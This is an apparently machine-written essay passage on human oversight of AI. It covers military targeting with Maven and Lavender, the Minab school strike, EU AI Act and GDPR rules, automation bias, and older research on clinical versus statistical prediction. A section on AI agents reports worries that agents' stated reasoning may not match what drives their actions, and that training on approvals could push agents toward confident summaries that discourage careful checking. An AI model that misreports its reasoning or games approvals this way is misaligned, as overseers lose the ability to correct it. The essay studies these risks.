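| Saved time goes to review | 5 minutes | 70 minutes | 8 |
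| Review stays the same | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 |
| Review shrinks too | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 100 |

Supporters have the second row in mind, and critics suspect that armies choose the third or fourth. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, sides with the critics. He says armed forces use these systems primarily to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that operators have extremely little time to review them. Even in the third row, where each target gets as much review as before, the team would make almost four times as many mistakes if its error rate stayed the same.

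### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has tried to find out what happened to civilians after American forces began using Maven. Shabibi's analysis for the group covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared its records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third is calculated by division.

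| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The shares in the last row correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and at least 31 of 153. With so few strikes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

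The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the earlier standard of near certainty for strikes there. That change alone could produce more strikes and more deaths in each. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare those strikes with others. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That conclusion is fair, although the looser standard could also have hidden a modest reduction.

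### Short checks in Gaza

The best-known reports from Gaza concern human approval of targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described a program called Lavender, which picked out people by their apparent links to Hamas. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) puts the number of potential targets at one stage at 37,000. An unnamed Israeli intelligence source recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, checking dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another program, the Gospel, also produced targets very quickly.

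At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people would take one person about 206 hours, or five working weeks, but the source's own fifty checks would take only about 17 minutes. Unless other duties filled the day, the number of names does not explain why the checks were so short. The source seems to have regarded them as a formality. If so, a longer minimum time would have achieved little unless reviewers also had something to look for and permission to reject names.

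The Israeli military, by contrast, says that any target an AI system selects goes through a process designed to ensure meaningful human involvement before an attack. Defenders of its practice add that standing procedures limit AI to early intelligence gathering, after which other staff corroborate the information and legal advisers review the proposed attack. Both this account and the claim about 20-second checks could be accurate, because an officer can complete a required step in 20 seconds and someone else may check more carefully later. Outsiders would need records of how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected to settle the matter. The use of AI to help produce targets in Gaza is not in serious dispute, but the 20-second claim rests on testimony from inside the army that the public cannot test.

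### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and counts at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, the county prosecutor replaced an earlier figure of 168 with a final toll of 156, including 120 students and an unborn child. A UN communication in July still mentioned at least 168 deaths, but not as a final count.

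The UN mission found that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and saw reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's own preliminary inquiry also pointed to American responsibility. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders put off ordering a standard intelligence review. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

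Explanations of what went wrong therefore come mostly from unnamed officials. A Bloomberg investigation published in September, summarised by EconoTimes, cited people involved in the internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces whose base was next door. The Maven Smart System then recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. O'Connor also mentions reports of ignored warnings. One of these may be a note identifying the site as a school, which the military missed, according to the technology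 news site The Decoder.

Others put less of the blame on AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Semafor's sources agreed. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. His view fits Bloomberg's description of Maven as one source of advice in a human decision. If he is right, having a human in the loop did not prevent the strike.

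The explanations can also overlap. A clerk or analyst can fail to update a record, a program can turn that record into a recommendation, and an officer can trust the recommendation too much. The system still contributed to the error if its speed made the human mistakes harder to notice. The unpublished review is the most likely place to find evidence on whether it did.

Giving reviewers more time with the same file would probably not have saved the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. That comparison would have shown new walls and a separate entrance. The school also had a public website with photographs of its students. Because buildings don't move, staff could have made these checks before the war with very little delay. Minab therefore supports Stewart and Hinds's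 reply about the whole chain. A pause would have been most useful while staff were developing the target, when they could still have gathered new evidence.

A later strike might have killed fewer people even if nobody had found the error. Many of the bereaved parents said they heard about the school's closure half an hour or less before the attack, and teachers had stayed to get the children out. With a few more hours, they could have emptied the building. Planners who thought the site was a military facility would not have delayed the strike for this reason, but W in the test above stands for this kind of gain.

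The pace of the campaign left little time for either kind of delay. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This pace suggests that people had many files to check and could easily have missed a wrong label, although it doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people work on a campaign at once.

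### Changes after the strike

Central Command responded with more checks and more AI. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise a strike. Analysts now also receive more public information about civilian activity near a target. Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use.

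A flag of this kind pauses only the strikes where something seems wrong, so staff can take a second look without delaying the rest. It is a better answer to Minab than a fixed delay for every target because it gives the reviewer a reason for doubt. The Decoder describes a similar proposal, in which software would compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

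The remedy is limited because Maven cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. A wrong label stays there until a person changes it, and some defence officials still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors. Staff may also start to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound, which would be an omission error like those Skitka observed in the flight simulator. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent it. He thinks the greatest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, because a force that does not assess its strikes cannot learn whether its tools make things better or worse.

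### A rule for stopping

Brian Hudson proposes a pause on a larger scale in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The military would have to suspend an AI system in comparable missions if there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would examine the data and approvals, and the public would receive an explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. A defence bill before the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, but would not automatically suspend any system. The ICRC has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability or legality.

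Such a rule would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it might prevent a second strike based on the same records. Stopping would also no longer depend on an operator who has seconds to decide and no access to the underlying data. But suspending Maven would not correct the database, so staff working by hand would see the same wrong label, perhaps with less chance of a warning. Congress would also have to define "grave" and "credible" precisely enough that commanders could not argue their way out of a suspension during a war and the enemy could not trigger one with a false report.

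The military would also need to know which strikes involved AI. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of a wave of attacks on more than 85 targets, and that month Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets for the attacks. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described. Unless commanders record the use of AI when they approve each strike, nobody can tell when a stop rule should apply.

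## Laws that require human oversight and the argument that they give false assurance

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for many civilian AI systems, though it does not apply to military ones like Maven. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also restricts fully automated decisions. US policymakers increasingly treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard for AI in government, as Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Critics think such rules mostly give false assurance. The rules require less than people might suppose, and whether the critics are right depends partly on those requirements.

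### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover *high-risk* systems. These include software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of Article 14 concerns the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

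- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The fourth item is the power to refuse, which includes reversing an output that has already taken effect. Reversal helps a rejected loan applicant more than a patient who has had the wrong operation. The stop button mainly serves a person on the loop. Article 14 does not specify whether a provider should put people in the loop or on it, how many errors the overseers should catch, or how long they should have for each case.

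The item on automation bias is weak. A provider could probably satisfy it with a warning in the training material, but people who know that a machine can fail may still defer to it, as Skitka's students did.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each person would reject half of the false matches and 5 per cent of the true ones. If they judge independently, together they stop 75 per cent of the false matches but also reject almost 10 per cent of the true ones. The gain shrinks if the second person knows that the first has already agreed, or if a poor photograph misleads both. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement does not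 apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed. This is a stop rule for the whole organisation, like the one Hudson proposes for military AI. Otherwise, deployers are largely free to organise the work as they like. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or who the human in the loop is.

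None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Date from which the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

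The National Law Review notes that the date for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that buys hiring software in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are unchanged. There is no practical evidence yet of how well the Act's version of oversight works, so critics have to argue from older rules and research on people.

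### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

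If a human reviews the case meaningfully before the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and neither do the rights that go with its exceptions. Companies therefore have a reason to add a reviewer for appearance's sake. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines, quoted in the Dutch regulator's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement" and that its oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

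The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not be able to give one.

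After SCHUFA, a company cannot rely solely on a human at another company having made the final decision. But it is hard to say how much influence that human must have. A bank that follows nearly every low score may be deferring blindly, or its staff may have examined the applications and found the scores correct. The agreement rate cannot distinguish these cases because it counts both correct acceptances and missed errors as agreement. Distinguishing them requires some evidence of what the staff do when a score is wrong.

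### What regulators count as meaningful intervention

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held a consultation on this issue in March 2025 and announced its final guidance that July, in *Better decision-making with AI*. The consultation document consists of questions for organisations, which the regulator stresses are not a checklist. Many of them concern what the reviewer knows. For example, a program might flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late when the worker had been at the dentist. A reviewer who sees only the program's data will probably miss this. The regulator warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider facts that the program ignored.

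The regulator asks how many cases each reviewer handles a day and whether there is a quota, but it sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision. It also asks whether reviewers can overrule the program in practice. In one of its examples, a manager has the authority to reject a performance alert and sees at once that it concerns the wrong employee, but cannot change the record because nobody has ever shown the manager how.

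Some of the suggestions would test whether the oversight works. Reviewers could decide a sample of cases before the program does, so that the organisation can compare the answers. They could also receive a few random cases among the flagged ones, so that they cannot safely assume every case is suspicious. Most of the other questions concern working conditions, and an organisation could give good answers to all of them and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

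The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has already had trouble meeting this standard when using automated tools to select cases for further attention. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), told it that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did, and either failing was a serious concern. In earlier advice, the AP (2024) had accepted automated selection without a specific law only if a person then reviews the case meaningfully, and if the organisation has examined the risk of discrimination in advance and keeps checking for it.

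In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *TechDispatch #2/2025*. The paper says it offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot settle what Article 14 or Article 22 means. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risks to the people affected.

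Article 14 does not address the intentions of the people overseeing a system. The EDPS illustrates why they matter with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. A program compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory stop them, but management wanted a high volume, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review. More training or a better stop button would not have changed what those employees were trying to achieve.

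The EDPS also recommends a presumption of automation, under which the deployer should treat a system as if it were acting alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This fits the reasoning in SCHUFA. It is also a sensible rule for planning, because an organisation that expects its reviewers to catch errors has less reason to test the system thoroughly before using it.

### Green's two steps

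Ben Green made the best-known version of the sceptics' case before the AI Act existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rested on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

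The evidence for the first step comes largely from experiments in which people take bad advice or reject good advice. Walter (2023), writing about the draft AI Act, reaches a similar view from some of the same research and calls the draft's failure to address human error in supervision a weighty omission. The final text does mention automation bias. But "cannot" is too strong for the evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with artificial tasks. Even Skitka's students refused some of the wrong directives. On this evidence, it is wrong to base a policy on the assumption that overseers will catch nearly every error, but it may be reasonable to assume they will catch some.

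The second step in the argument is that a promise of human oversight can help justify the use of a flawed system. In *State v. Loomis*, in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although the vendor kept its workings secret. The court relied partly on judges' discretion to disagree with the score. That discretion would have offered little protection if judges could not tell when a score was wrong, yet it helped to make the program lawful. The EDPS gives a commercial example in Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. It says the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

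These examples show that people use human review to justify a system. They do not show how often an agency would have rejected the system if the law had not offered that justification, which matters a good deal for Green's conclusion. In a hypothetical welfare office that decides 1,000 claims, officials working by hand would get 60 wrong. A program would get 100 wrong, and reviewers would correct 20 of those without spoiling any correct decisions, leaving 80 wrong.

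| What the office would do if no rule on oversight existed | Errors without the rule | Errors with the program and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Use the program alone | 100 | 80 |
| Keep deciding by hand | 60 | 80 |

The rule prevents 20 errors in the first row but causes 20 in the second, because the office adopts a bad program that it would otherwise have rejected. With these invented figures, the rule does more good than harm only if the office was more than 50% likely to use the program anyway. If the program alone made 40 errors, the rule would help in both cases. False assurance therefore does the most damage when a system is worse than what it replaces and officials would have hesitated to use it without a reviewer. It can also hide harms that a count of errors leaves out, such as errors that fall mainly on one group of claimants.

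### Who takes the blame

The claim that oversight shifts blame has a history in aviation and nuclear power. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a system over which they had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Management had ignored clogging filters for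 weeks and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described the wider problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

Elish does not claim that the operators at Three Mile Island were blameless. They overrode a machine that was right, which was a false refusal in terms of the four outcomes. An override is dangerous when its users cannot see the state of the system, and these operators would have done better without one. That danger is relevant to Article 14, though Elish's metaphor does not bring it out. The Act requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and interpret its output, and a provider that supplied a stop button without this information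 would repeat the mistake made at the plant.

Human operators can face criminal charges as well as blame in the press. When Elish wrote, the safety driver in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg faced possible charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was watching a television show at the time, so she was not blameless. They also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Companies can expect a driver's attention to wander when the job is the dull one of watching a car that nearly always drives itself.

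The AI Act could indirectly create moral crumple zones. Article 26 requires the overseer to have authority, and after an accident a company may cite that authority as a reason to hold the overseer responsible. This could happen even though the Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and an overseer who misses an error does not breach Article 14. Doctors already face a similar problem with malpractice claims. Under the ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, an overseer who has authority but not ability should not be held responsible, but the Act has no such rule.

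### When the overseer is also the user

Green and Elish wrote mainly about people whose job was to operate or supervise a system. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, turn ordinary users into supervisors. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug has to approve its commands, judge its plan and foresee what could go wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make this supervision very difficult and that people become less able to do it the longer they use them.

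Agents are hard to oversee because they produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them. They also ask users to approve so many routine actions that users pay less attention to each request, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Users then take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code must be correct if it passes the tests. The written record does not always help, because the reasoning an agent gives may not match what drove its actions.

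The claim about skill, which Buijsman and colleagues also make, goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Operators lose practice when routine work is automated, but still have to step in when something unusual and difficult happens. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of the studies they cite are preliminary, such as one that found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Most of the studies also concern people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who check its work. The argument is convincing for programmers working with an agent, who do both, but less so for radiologists who still read every scan themselves, as in the breast-screening trial.

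Mitchell and colleagues' most original worry is that training could make users less likely to check an agent's work carefully. Developers often improve agents using feedback from users, and they may count an approval as a success. Tired users approve quickly, particularly if the agent's summary is confident and easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, which would make careful checking less likely, even if no developer intended this. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show it at work in any existing product, but it follows from counting careless approvals the same as considered ones.

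They also consider the reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but people may still be able to learn to supervise agents. It suggests that they will learn more slowly, and perhaps after some serious mistakes.

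### The person affected

All of these arguments concern the person overseeing the AI system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that this leaves out the person whose life the decision changes. Most of Ji's paper is about large choices such as a career. It takes the word *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for a choice that transforms a person, is hard to undo and means giving up other lives they could have led. An *illusion* of opting arises when an AI system seems to offer someone a meaningful choice of this kind while weakening their ability to make it. For example, a student might choose a degree because a system ranks it as the realistic option, without being able to examine what "realistic" meant.

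In a short passage on human oversight, Ji accepts that automation bias among professionals is a real problem but thinks the research focuses on the wrong person. Ji thinks we should also ask whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and influence the terms on which others make it. In Kozlovski's example, a biased program rejected a job applicant named April. A more alert personnel executive might have helped her, but so might a right to see the reasons and reply to them, which would not have depended on the executive noticing a problem.

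Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. None of these rights apply under that article if a human has meaningfully reviewed the case, even though the reviewer may be wrong. The law thus treats the review as a substitute for hearing from the person affected. The AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or assist in decisions about them. Its Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

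Ji would not consider a right of appeal enough, because an appeal usually begins after someone else has set the goal, such as admission or credit. This objection seems right for a system that steers teenagers towards careers, but it matters less to someone who was refused a mortgage because of another person's debts. That applicant knows they want a house, and a chance to correct the record would help them more than a deeper account of how they came to want one. Affected people are also useful to the overseer because they often have facts that the program lacks.

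### What follows if oversight is weak

If reviewers miss most errors, legislators can drop the oversight requirement and let the system act alone, ban the system, or improve the oversight until it works. The choice also depends on how good the system is without a reviewer, how good the alternative to the system would be, and how much better the reviewers could become.

Walter comes closest to dropping the requirement for human oversight, and would use human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harmful outcomes in the given case. That is reasonable for a system that performs well alone. If the system performs poorly, removing an ineffective reviewer does not reduce its errors and lets through the few that the reviewer would have caught, so Walter's condition must be combined with some other control on the system itself.

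A ban makes most sense if the objection is to using the machine at all and would remain even if the reviewers were excellent. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns organisations that long lists of questions about human intervention can hide the larger problem that the decision itself may be unethical. It cites France as a country that prohibits algorithmic decisions in the legal domain. Weak oversight can also support a ban where errors are grave and cannot be caught another way. It does not support a ban where the machine makes fewer errors than the officials it would replace, unless people are owed a human decision for the kind of reasons Amoroso and Tamburrini give.

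To make oversight real, Mitchell and colleagues would have developers build in moments that require thought and group related actions so that a person can review them together. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. No one who benefits from an output's approval would be responsible for approving it. The EDPS and the Dutch regulator recommend many of the same measures. These measures take money and time, and a company that bought an agent to save both may prefer a cheaper, quicker way to comply. Elish's argument that blame should match control is compatible with any of the three responses. An employer could satisfy it by giving operators more control or by accepting more of the blame.

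Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Failure at either stage would block that use of the algorithm without banning the technology generally. Green thinks that under current policies, an agency adopts the system first and the presence of a human serves as the justification.

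The proposal would address the problem in the table above because the welfare office would have to compare the program and its reviewers with officials working by hand. The 80 errors with the program, compared with 60 by hand, would count against adoption. Article 14 does not require this comparison. It requires a provider to make effective oversight possible, while Green would require the agency to show that its own staff can oversee the program effectively.

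The evidence can be simple. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations plant *canaries*, or known errors, among the real cases to see whether the overseer notices. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the agency could estimate their catch rate at 60 per cent, plus or minus about 14 points. It would also have to count how often they rejected sound advice. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so the agency would need to repeat the exercise once the system had been in use for some months.

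Green's plan still has gaps. An agency that wants a system will be tempted to write a favourable justification, and public review will help only if somebody outside the agency has the time and knowledge to challenge it. The plan also covers only governments. Banks and employers have no electorate to approve their software, so a regulator would have to demand the evidence from them. The Dutch authority's letter to the tax office shows that a regulator can do this under existing law, since the authority treated a failure to demonstrate meaningful intervention as a serious concern in itself.

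## The case for refusing less often

Critics of oversight laws worry mainly that reviewers accept wrong advice. Older research suggests the opposite problem, that people overrule formulas too readily and would make better decisions if they refused less often. This argument began in psychology, decades before AI systems were giving advice.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl believe this was the first comparison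 of its kind (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

In *clinical* prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head, while in *statistical* prediction a fixed rule combines them. Both can use the same facts, including subjective ones such as a nurse's impression that a patient seems withdrawn. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of the two methods and found that the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in essentially all of them. Robyn Dawes later found that simple linear models beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success.

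Grove and Meehl summarise a much larger review of 136 studies, which covered medical diagnosis, parole, job performance, bankruptcy and much else.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| People clearly more accurate | 8 |

A difference counted as "clear" if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. People usually had all the information that the formula used, and more. Their training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that favoured people had nothing obvious in common, so they do not show where human judgement is better.

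Almost half of the studies were ties, which Grove and Meehl count in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But the studies mostly tested people as a replacement for the formula, not as reviewers who see its answer and may refuse it. The review also left out some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement on hard cases, because doing so would have given them an unfair advantage. The review is therefore weak evidence about people who step in only when they feel sure.

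### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. We should then disregard the formula. The NarxCare patient whose record included painkillers for a pet is a similar case, because the doctor could learn a decisive fact that the program lacked. Each kind of fact is rare, but there are many kinds, and together they might affect a sizable share of cases.

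Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to argue against overruling a formula whenever people see a broken leg. Suppose a formula gets 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right and a clinician gets 700. If they disagree on 200 cases, exactly one of them is right each time. They score the same on the other 800, so the formula's lead of 50 must come from the disagreements, with the formula right in 125 and the clinician in 75. Clinicians can be right in most of their disagreements with a formula only if they are more accurate overall, which was clearly true in just 8 of the 136 studies. In the tied studies, clinicians must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

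People see more "broken-leg" exceptions to a formula than there are because they remember when they could have corrected it and forget that the same habit would have spoiled some of its right answers. Most supposed exceptions are also much less certain than the original broken-leg example, in which anyone can see the hip cast and everyone knows that it keeps a person at home. A parole officer who thinks a prisoner's new relationship will steady him may be wrong about the relationship, its effect, or both.

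However, the arithmetic covers all disagreements, and Grove and Meehl accept that many have nothing to do with special facts. Clinicians may weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. For example, 20 of the 200 disagreements above might be real broken legs, and the clinician might be right in 18 of those but in only 57 of the other 180. Banning clinicians from overruling the formula in the 20 broken-leg cases would then cause more errors. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to trust the formula in general and to overrule it only for clear-cut exceptions. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

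### Algorithm aversion

People may also reject a formula because they have seen it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They predicted how past business students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same facts. Some participants first saw how well they did on 15 practice forecasts, some saw how well the model did, some saw both, and some saw neither. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

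The model was off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants by 27, so choosing the model paid better. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, the model made about half as much error as the participants, and seeing its results still made people less likely to choose it. This also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

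Participants were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

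These findings seem to conflict with automation bias, since Skitka's students kept following a faulty aid in the flight simulator. But those students had to check their gauges to find the aid's errors, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's errors directly. People may lose trust in a machine after seeing its mistakes, but keep following it when they would have to look for them. If so, they refuse the wrong things, because a visible error makes them readier to refuse good advice as well as bad.

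The experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice, so participants could not follow the model in most cases and refuse it in a few. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An employer who thinks staff reject a good formula too often might therefore do better to let them adjust its forecasts within narrow limits than to forbid adjustments.

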